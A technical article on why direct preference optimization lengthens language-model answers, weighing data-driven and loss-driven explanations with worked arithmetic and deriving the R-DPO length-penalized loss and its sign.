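# Length penalties and length-debiased rewards in direct preference optimization

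## How DPO scores a response, and how added length is measured

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, a chosen one that a judge preferred and a rejected one. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model to the preference pairs and then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO replaces both stages with one classification loss.

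Models often write longer answers after DPO. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two standard datasets, and its answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Researchers have since proposed three families of correction: a length penalty, rewards computed from equal or averaged token counts, and a discount on surplus tokens. (Tokens are the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes.) Nearly all of these corrections change a single quantity in the DPO loss, so this section starts with the loss.

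### From a preference pair to the loss

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that only the difference in reward decides how likely a judge is to prefer one response to the other:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

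Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

The other ingredient is the objective that RLHF maximizes:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training, usually the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses is from the reference model's, and the coefficient β sets how strongly to penalize that divergence. Without the penalty, the model could drift to text on which the reward is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

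This objective has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns it into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$ over the model's own responses. That average equals the KL divergence from $\pi_\theta$ to the distribution below, minus a term, $\log Z(x)$, that the model cannot affect:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

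A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, a reward 0.1 higher than another response's multiplies the relative odds by $e$, about 2.7. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. The size of a reward therefore means little unless β is known.

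The obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. DPO gets around it by solving the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term is the same for both and drops out of the difference that Bradley-Terry needs. What remains is to put the model in training in place of the unknown optimum and fit it to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood:

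$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \beta\,\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The sequence log-ratio of a response, $s_\theta(y)$, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that response. Multiplying it by β gives the implicit reward. The margin, Δ, is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. At the first training step the two models are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, regardless of how long its responses are.

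The gradient shows what a training step does with a pair. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ with respect to Δ is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, and the frozen reference model contributes nothing, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

(The appendix of the DPO paper prints the terms inside σ in the opposite order. The version in its main text, which this one follows, is correct.)

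The bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, σ(−Δ), is the pair weight. It starts at 0.5, falls to 0.12 when the margin Δ reaches 2, and rises to 0.88 when Δ drops to −2, so training gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly and more to pairs it ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

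### The implicit reward as a sum over tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the implicit reward is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

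where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose training has made each token of a 300-token response about 2% more probable than it was. The log-ratio is then about 300 × 0.02 = 6, and at β = 0.1 the implicit reward is 0.6. A 150-token response with the same change per token would get 0.3.

The terms need not be positive, though. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO again with each token, rather than the whole response, as the unit of choice. It finds that, at the optimum, a token's term equals the reward for that token plus the change it makes in the expected future value of the response. A token that worsens the prospects of the answer gets a negative term. When the terms are summed over the response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus a starting value that depends only on the prompt. That starting value drops out of the margin, just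 as $Z(x)$ did.

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is also a sum with one term per token, so token counts affect a DPO update through both the pair weight and the number of terms in each gradient. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether this makes answers longer or whether the judges' length preferences are enough to explain the added length.

### Why one log-ratio is not a KL divergence

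Some of the literature on length uses a confusing name for the sequence log-ratio. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, call the log-ratio of a single response its "KL divergence", and describe the DPO margin as a discrepancy between two of them. The actual KL divergence is an average:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

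The KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model is defined for a prompt, not for a single response, and it is never negative. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The log-ratio is log 1.6 = 0.47 for A and log 0.4 = −0.92 for B. The KL divergence is the average of these log-ratios, weighted by how often the trained model writes each response, which is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19. Averaging the log-ratios over a fixed dataset that contains A and B equally often gives −0.22, which can't be a KL divergence because it is negative.

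That last number is the important one because DPO trains on a fixed dataset. On a trained model's own outputs, the expected log-ratio never falls as tokens are added, since each token adds a conditional KL divergence of zero or more. *LaSeR* (2025), a paper about training reasoning models, shows this pattern in 32 solutions that one such model wrote to a competition mathematics problem. The cumulative log-ratio tended to rise with the token count in every solution, and longer solutions tended to end with a higher log-ratio. The pattern need not hold for the chosen and rejected responses in a DPO dataset, which usually come from other models and whose log-ratios may rise or fall as tokens are added.

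Papers also differ in how they report the real divergence. The DPO paper sums it over the whole sequence. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) estimates it per token on the trained model's outputs, and reports 0.033 for DPO on a model of 0.5 billion parameters whose answers average 384 tokens. That is about 13 over a full answer, so per-token and whole-sequence figures should not go in the same table column.

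### The data and the benchmark

Four preference datasets supply most of the evidence on length.

- HH-RLHF, from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, holds crowdworkers' choices between two model responses in a conversation, with separate sets for helpfulness and harmlessness. Park and colleagues measured mean lengths of 79.6 tokens for chosen responses and 75.7 for rejected ones.
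- TL;DR, from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), holds hired labelers' comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. Its makers kept only posts with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, precisely to limit the effect of length. The means are 37.9 tokens for chosen summaries and 35.2 for rejected ones.
- UltraFeedback, which *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced, holds responses from several language models with scores from GPT-4. In the usual paired version, as *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the top-scoring response is the chosen one and a random pick from the other three is the rejected one, for about 61,000 training pairs.
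- MultiPref holds 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two experts and two crowdworkers judged each comparison, out of a pool of 227 people.

The average length gaps in the first two are small, 5% and 8%. But in MultiPref pairs where one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, Ferrara and colleagues found that the longer one won with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time.

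Many papers test models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The judge is strongly biased toward long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared new answers from the baseline model with its standard ones. The new answers had a win rate of 22.9% when the model was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

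Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences with three terms:

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\!\big(\text{standardized length difference}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The subscripts $m$ and $b$ denote the tested model and the baseline, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The tanh makes very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions gives the controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would have been if the two answers had been equally long.

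Under this correction the baseline's range shrank to 41.9–51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the improvement). The control is only partial, since Claude 2.1 still went from 18.2% with concise prompting to 30.3% with verbose prompting, compared with 9.2% and 24.4% before the correction. Some of that gain may be real, because a more detailed answer can be better, and the regression cannot separate this from length bias. Still, a training method that shortens answers is probably scored somewhat too low. Controlled win rates also depend on which version of GPT-4 is the judge, so they are safest to compare within one paper.

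### The share of added length removed

A win rate, controlled or not, leaves open how much longer the model's answers have become. For that one needs three average lengths on the same prompts: the reference model's, the DPO model's, and that of a model trained with the corrected loss. Ferrara and colleagues combine them into one number, the share of added length removed:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{DPO length} - \text{method length}}{\text{DPO length} - \text{reference length}}$$

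*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports response lengths on AlpacaEval 2 that illustrate the measure. Llama3-8B-Instruct averaged 326 tokens before preference training and 393 after DPO, so DPO added 67. One of the corrected losses gave an average of 368, which removed 25 of the 67 added tokens, or 37%. A method averaging 393 tokens would score 0%, and one averaging 326 would score 100%. A method averaging 300 would score 139% because its responses would be shorter than the reference model's, and one averaging 410 would score −25% because its responses would be longer than DPO's.

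The reference model's length is a convenient baseline, but nobody has shown that it is the right length, so a score of 100% is not a target. Ferrara and colleagues note that a longer answer is sometimes better. The baseline also differs between papers. Ferrara and colleagues fine-tuned their own reference model on the responses that most annotators preferred, whereas the reference in the example above is a finished chat model from Meta.

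The measure is unreliable when DPO adds almost no length, because the denominator is then close to zero. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, Liu and colleagues found that DPO lengthened the answers of their Llama2-13B base model by only 21 tokens, from 170 to 191. A length penalty cut them to 150 tokens, which counts as removing 195% of the added length, and each further token of difference would change that figure by almost five points. DPO shortened the MT-Bench answers of their Qwen2-7B-Instruct model from 359 tokens to 321, which makes the denominator negative. A method that produced 343-token answers, *longer* than DPO's, would then count as removing 58% of the added length. The share is meaningful only where DPO adds clearly more length than the spread between repeated training runs. DPO meets this condition on MultiPref, where it added 96 tokens to the 0.5-billion-parameter model's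 answers, with a 95% interval over three runs of under 4 tokens either way. Ferrara and colleagues gave no share for Markdown formatting, where DPO's shift was smaller than its interval.

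## Does the DPO loss itself favour longer answers?

Researchers disagree about why DPO lengthens answers. The cause may be the preference pairs. If judges prefer long responses, a model trained with any loss that fits their choices will learn to produce them. The cause may instead be the loss itself, in which case DPO would lengthen answers even if judges had no preference about length. A length penalty makes most sense in the first case, and a change to how the loss counts tokens makes most sense in the second. Most arguments on either side rest on a few easily checked steps of arithmetic.

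### The length gap in the data

Judges' preference for longer responses looks tiny in the training data, which is an obvious objection to the usual explanation that the model learns to write longer answers from this preference. In the data that Park and colleagues used, chosen responses are on average only 3.9 tokens longer than rejected ones in HH-RLHF and 2.7 tokens longer in TL;DR. These gaps are 0.05 and 0.2 of the standard deviations in length, which are about 74 and 14 tokens. In UltraFeedback, the longer response wins in at most 56% of the 61,000 pairs, since Lu and colleagues extracted 27,000 pairs in which the chosen response was the shorter one.

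Gaps like these may explain answers twice as long as those in the data. DPO's optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so when β is small, slight differences in reward become large differences in probability. A model that only copied the chosen responses would write answers of the same length as them.

The formulas of the previous section give a rough size for the effect. Suppose the two responses in a pair are independent samples from the reference model, with lengths $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ and rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ that are not far apart. Under Bradley-Terry, the judge picks the first response with probability of about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14(r_1 - r_2)$. The average length gap between chosen and rejected responses is then

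$$\mathbb{E}\big[|y_w| - |y_l|\big] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell_1-\ell_2)(r_1-r_2)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}(\ell, r)$$

The same covariance determines how far the optimum moves the average length. To first order, reweighting responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ adds $\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, r)/\beta$ tokens, so

$$\text{added length} \approx \frac{\text{length gap in the data}}{\beta}$$

| Dataset | Average length in the data | Length gap | Predicted added tokens at β = 0.5 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.05 |
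|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 77.7 | 3.9 | 8 | 39 | 78 |
| TL;DR | 36.6 | 2.7 | 5 | 27 | 54 |

On this estimate, the 5% gap in HH-RLHF is enough to make answers 50% longer at β = 0.1 and twice as long at β = 0.05. The estimate is crude because the responses in these datasets came from other models, and because a first-order formula is questionable for TL;DR, where the predicted shift at β = 0.1 is already two standard deviations. Still, the order of magnitude is about right, and so is the effect of β, since Park and colleagues trained at all three values and got longer answers at smaller ones. The gap's small size is therefore not a good reason to rule out the data.

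The covariance doesn't show why longer responses win. Judges may like length for its own sake, or the longer answers may be better. Sometimes the gap comes from how people built the dataset. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes Code-Preference-Pairs, a coding dataset of about 55,000 pairs in which the chosen program has inline explanations and the rejected one has a planted bug with no comment on it. In some pairs, the two programs do the same thing and the chosen one just has more commentary.

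### Lengths that the data do not cover

Park and colleagues favor a different explanation, extrapolation. They measured implicit reward in models trained at β = 0.1. On the dataset's chosen and rejected responses, the reward of the model trained without a length penalty had little or no correlation with length. On answers the models wrote themselves, length explained 30–46% of the variance in reward (the R² of a linear regression; the range includes models trained with a penalty). They conclude that the implicit reward acquires a length bias outside its training data, and that the model exploits this bias.

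Both parts of this finding are compatible with the data explanation. If judges in HH-RLHF prefer longer answers just enough to produce a 3.9-token gap, the reward rises by only about 0.05 for each standard deviation of length, which would be very hard to see among individual responses.

The high R² is also weaker evidence than it looks, because on a model's own outputs the expected log-ratio never falls as tokens are added, whatever the model has learned. Suppose DPO changed a model's wording but not the lengths of its answers, with a KL divergence of 0.02 per token. At β = 0.1, its 100-token answers would have an average implicit reward of 0.2 and its 200-token answers 0.4. A regression would find a clear length effect even though the model has no preference for length. A cleaner test would apply the same reward to long answers from another model.

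The DPO loss is computed only on the recorded pairs, so nothing in training corrects the model when its own answers run longer than anything in the data. This happened early in the HH-RLHF run at β = 0.1, where answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, had peaked by then, but length and KL divergence kept rising.

Extrapolation alone doesn't explain a bias toward long answers, though. A reward that is unconstrained outside the data could just as easily overrate very short answers, so something in the preference pairs or the loss must bias it toward long ones.

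### Whether a longer chosen response gets a larger update

Lu and colleagues argue that the DPO loss does favour longer answers, because it sums over tokens. In their account, a chosen response that is longer than the rejected one has more terms in its sum, so DPO overestimates its reward, and DPO underestimates the reward when the chosen response is shorter. Overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient, so the model learns mostly from long chosen responses and becomes verbose.

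The first step depends on the sign of the terms. For example, one pair could have a 300-token chosen response and a 150-token rejected one, and a second pair could have these lengths swapped, with β = 0.1 for both.

- If training has made every token about 2% more probable, the margins are 0.1 × (6 − 3) = 0.3 for the first pair and −0.3 for the second. This is the case that Lu and colleagues have in mind.
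- If every token has become about 2% *less* probable, the signs flip, and the long chosen response has the underestimated reward.
- If chosen tokens have gained 2% and rejected tokens have lost 2%, which is the change DPO aims for, both margins are 0.9. It then makes no difference which response is longer.

The step from reward to gradient has a bigger problem, because the pair weight, σ(−Δ), falls as the margin grows. In the first case above, the pair with the overestimated reward has a weight of 0.43 and the other has 0.57. Lu and colleagues corrected their gradient equation to use σ(−Δ) between the first and last versions of the paper, but in the last version they still say that overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient. For the pair weight, this would be true only if the weight were σ(Δ).

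There is a better argument for the same conclusion, which the paper also makes: the gradient has one term per token. When training starts, every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, whatever the lengths. The number of terms is then all that distinguishes long responses from short ones. The first pair pushes 300 tokens up and 150 down, and the second pushes 150 up and 300 down. Later the pair weights work against this. If the margins are $d$ and $-d$, the first pair's weight is $e^{-d}$ times the second's, which cancels a two-to-one advantage in token count once $d$ reaches log 2, or about 0.69. (Counting terms overstates the advantage anyway, because the gradients of different tokens point in different directions and partly cancel.)

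So longer responses do have more influence on early updates. But this applies to long rejected responses just as much as to long chosen ones. For two responses $a$ and $b$, the gradients at the first step are

$$g(a \succ b) = -\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid x)\big) = -\,g(b \succ a)$$

At the start of training, swapping the labels exactly reverses the update. If the labels were random, the first updates would therefore average out to zero, even if one response in every pair were ten times as long as the other. When each pair appears equally often in both orders, the average loss is $-\tfrac12[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)]$, which is lowest at Δ = 0, where the model starts. DPO therefore has no built-in drift toward long answers. The sum over tokens gives long responses more influence, in the direction set by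 their labels.

(This argument is about labels that carry no information. When labels do reflect quality, the model moves away from its starting point and the mirror symmetry can break, so a bias could still creep in during training.)

### The experiment with long and short subsets

Lu and colleagues also have experimental evidence from two subsets of UltraFeedback with 27,000 pairs each. The chosen response was always longer than the rejected one in the first subset and always shorter in the second. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT, an open 13-billion-parameter model, on each subset, separately with DPO and with SamPO, their own method, which computes the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses from equal numbers of sampled tokens. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of math, instruction following, common sense, knowledge and truthfulness.

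| Training data | DPO | Equal token counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |

The untrained model scored 49.69, so DPO on the short subset made the model much worse. About two-thirds of the drop comes from one benchmark, IFEval, where the score fell from 37.17 to 6.00. IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, some of which set a minimum length, so a model that had learned to answer in a few words would fail many of them.

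Lu and colleagues attribute the collapse to underestimated rewards. But the shorter response is always the preferred one in this subset, so any loss that fits the labels will train the model to write shorter answers, and the model may have learned this too well under DPO. We can't distinguish these explanations using benchmark accuracy. Output lengths could have helped, but the comparison doesn't include them.

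Rerunning the experiment on the same pairs and labels with equal token counts shrank the difference between the subsets from 10.4 points to 1.0. This is good evidence that unequal token counts amplify whatever length preference the labels contain. It isn't evidence that DPO itself favours long answers, since the damage came from the subset that favoured short ones.

Lu and colleagues also think that training on only the long subset hurts performance, because DPO trained on the full dataset scored 51.97, about a point more than DPO trained on the long subset. That comparison is weak, since the full dataset has more than twice as many pairs.

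### Is the sum over tokens a mistake?

At the optimum, DPO's implicit reward equals the reward that RLHF's reward model is trained to output, up to a constant for each prompt, however many tokens the response has. If a 300-token response and a 150-token response should get the same reward, the per-token terms of the longer one are smaller on average, or more of them are negative. This counts against Lu and colleagues' claim that the dependence on length is a drawback unique to DPO, which they base on the fact that the reward model in RLHF outputs a single number for each response.

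The derivation also requires summing the per-token terms, because the RLHF objective is defined on the probabilities of whole responses. A loss that averages the terms or drops some of them is no longer guaranteed to have the RLHF optimum as its solution. Such a loss can still be useful, because a trained model is never exactly at the optimum and the exact solution reproduces the judges' preference for length anyway, but it has to be justified by empirical results.

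DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which removes a large effect of length but does not normalize the loss by length. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a 300-token response starts at −300 and a 150-token response at −150, and both log-ratios start at zero. But the changes during training still add up over 300 tokens in one case and 150 in the other. Djuhera and colleagues write the DPO margin as the difference between two whole-response log-ratios, and no term in it divides by length.

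### The likelihood-derivative argument

Liu and colleagues offer what they describe as a theoretical proof that DPO is sensitive to length. They treat the loss for one pair as a function of two numbers, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Writing these as $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{\pi_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{\pi_l}$$

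and the ratio of their sizes is

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_w}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_l}\right| = \frac{\pi_l}{\pi_w}$$

Every extra token multiplies the probability of a response by a number below one, so longer responses nearly always have lower probabilities. When the chosen response is longer, the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the chosen one's is therefore nearly always above one, and Liu and colleagues infer that DPO mainly makes the long chosen response more likely. When the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly makes it less likely, which need not make the short chosen response any more likely. They argue that these two effects together produce verbosity.

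The derivatives are correct, but training doesn't adjust $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ directly. It adjusts the model's parameters θ, and the chain rule adds a factor to each term. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi = \pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{\pi_w}\,\pi_w \nabla_\theta \log \pi_w + \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{\pi_l}\,\pi_l \nabla_\theta \log \pi_l = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_w - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_l\big)$$

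The probabilities cancel, so the ratio disappears and the two log-probabilities always get coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. The ratio was also implausibly large. With a log-probability of −1 per token, a 300-token chosen response and a 150-token rejected one give a ratio of $e^{150}$, or about $10^{65}$. If that number governed the update, DPO would effectively ignore the rejected response.

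Liu and colleagues support the argument with measurements on UltraFeedback, but these have a related problem. The measurements track the raw difference $\log \pi_w - \log \pi_l$ during training. In pairs with a longer chosen response, counting only tokens within the shared length raised the average difference by 19.66 for Llama2-13B-Chat and by 18.37 for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Surplus tokens have negative log-probabilities, so leaving them out of the chosen response raises the difference. The reference model also gives those tokens low probabilities, and DPO subtracts its log-probabilities, but the raw difference does not.

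The argument's claim that suppressing a long rejected response does little for a short chosen one doesn't depend on the ratio, and an ablation on Llama3-8B-Instruct gives it some support. When Liu and colleagues used their LD-DPO method to discount the surplus tokens of only the chosen responses, answers on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 393 tokens with DPO to 352. Discounting the surplus tokens of only the rejected responses reduced answers to 351 tokens, which is surprising. If pushing down the surplus tokens of a long rejected response made answers shorter, pushing them down less should have made answers longer.

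The surplus tokens in a longer rejected response may give the model an easy way to widen the margin. The model makes many of them slightly less probable, the pair weight falls, and the pair stops contributing before the model has learned much from the short chosen response. That would be a real bias in how DPO trains, and the mirror symmetry at the first step can't exclude it. So far the only evidence for it is one ablation on one model.

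### What survives of each explanation

Any explanation also has to account for how much the added length varies under the same loss. On UltraFeedback, Lu and colleagues found that DPO lengthened the AlpacaEval 2 answers of Tulu2-13B-SFT from 262 tokens to 372, but those of Llama3-8B-Instruct only from 421 to 422. They suggest that Llama3 was stable because Meta had already given it preference training. That can't fully explain the result, since Liu and colleagues started from the same model and dataset and got 67 added tokens. With Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, Park and colleagues saw a rise on MT-Bench from 252 tokens to 276. The amount of added length clearly doesn't depend on the DPO loss alone, but also depends heavily on the starting model and the training settings.

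The data explanation is the strongest. Small length gaps in the data can in principle produce large increases, because DPO divides them by β. Extrapolation explains why answers can grow longer than those in the data, but the R² values don't show that the reward has a length bias of its own.

The summation argument is correct in a weaker form. Unequal token counts amplify any length preference already in the labels, whether for longer or shorter answers. The claim that overestimated rewards get more weight is wrong, and so is the likelihood-ratio argument. It is still unclear whether long rejected responses introduce a bias. A direct test would be to train one model with DPO on pairs matched for length and another on pairs where length varies but doesn't predict the winner, then compare the lengths of their answers.

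## A length penalty in the margin: R-DPO

If judges' preference for long responses is the main cause of added length, the obvious correction is to penalize the model for every token. This is easy in RLHF, where one can subtract the penalty from an explicit reward. DPO has no explicit reward, so the penalty has to enter the loss through the derivation that removed the reward model. Park and colleagues derived this loss in March 2024 and called the method regularized DPO, or R-DPO.

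### The derivation

The starting point is the RLHF objective with a charge of λ for each token of the response:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda |y|\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

Here $r$ is still the reward that explains the judges' choices, including any liking they have for length. The penalty strength λ belongs to whoever trains the model. This objective has the same form as the original, with $r - \lambda|y|$ in place of $r$, so it has the same kind of solution:

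$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda|y|}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms, multiplying by β and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda |y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The value of $Z(x)$ differs from the one in plain DPO, because the sum over responses now includes the penalty. It still depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as before. With the model in training in place of the optimum, the loss is

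$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\Delta + \lambda(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

R-DPO differs from DPO only by a constant added to each pair's margin. The token counts are known before training starts, so the penalty takes almost no compute. The same algebra works if $|y|$ is replaced by any function $f(x,y)$ that a program can compute from a response, and the added constant is then $\lambda(f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l))$.

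R-DPO is also exactly equivalent to plain DPO with the length term built into the reference model, by multiplying the model's probability for each response by $e^{-\lambda|y|/\beta}$ and rescaling. At λ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, each extra token lowers a response's odds under the altered reference by about 10%, and 100 extra tokens lower them by a factor of about 22,000.

### Why the length term has a plus sign

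The plus sign looks like a mistake because the method is supposed to penalize length, yet a longer chosen response increases the value inside σ.

The judge chose between the responses without applying the length penalty, so the number inside σ should be the difference between their unpenalized rewards. At the optimum, the implicit reward equals $r - \lambda|y|$ plus a constant for the prompt, so the loss adds back λ for each token before comparing the two responses. When the chosen response is longer, this correction already accounts for part of its win, and the model has less left to learn from that pair. When it is shorter, the correction counts against it, and the model has to learn a larger margin to account for the win.

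With a minus sign, the loss would encourage longer answers. Its optimum would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r + \lambda|y|)/\beta}$, which adds $\lambda$ to the reward for every extra token. This error is common. In one version of their paper, Park and colleagues print the minus sign in the reward formula and in the loss, although their formula for the optimal policy penalizes length and so implies a plus sign. Only the plus sign fits their explanation that pairs with a shorter chosen response get more weight. It is also the only sign that fits their results, since a minus sign would have lengthened the answers. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), reproduces the minus sign and concludes from it that the penalty increases the gradient when the preferred response is longer, which is backwards for a method meant to shorten answers. It is therefore worth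 checking the sign before implementing R-DPO from a printed formula.

The same loss also follows from assuming that judges act on a response's quality plus a bonus of λ per token, and that the goal is to train a model on quality alone. The ordinary implicit reward then represents quality, the bonus enters Bradley-Terry as a separate term, and the result is again $\Delta + \lambda(|y_w| - |y_l|)$. Ferrara and colleagues derive their own loss this way, with a bias term for any attribute of a response, and write that a win "teaches less" when bias helps to explain it.

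The two derivations give λ different meanings. In the first, λ is the developer's preference, so no value is wrong. In the second, it is a fact about the judges, and a value that is too large overcorrects. The preference labels don't determine the right value. Ferrara and colleagues prove, for their more general model, that the labels are equally consistent with an attribute that makes responses better and with one that all judges are equally biased toward.

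### What changes in a gradient step

The length term contains no model parameters, so its derivative is zero. It survives only inside the pair weight:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(-\Delta - \lambda(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

For a single pair, the bracketed term in the gradient is the same as in DPO, so R-DPO changes only the gradient's size. Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for each example.

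At λ = 0.01, a pair with a 300-token chosen response and a 150-token rejected one has a length term of +1.5, so its weight starts at 0.18. If the lengths are swapped, the term is −1.5 and the weight starts at 0.82. Without the length term, both weights would start at 0.5. The difference persists during training. The weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 0.5 for the first pair and 3.5 for the second, compared with 2 for both without the length term.

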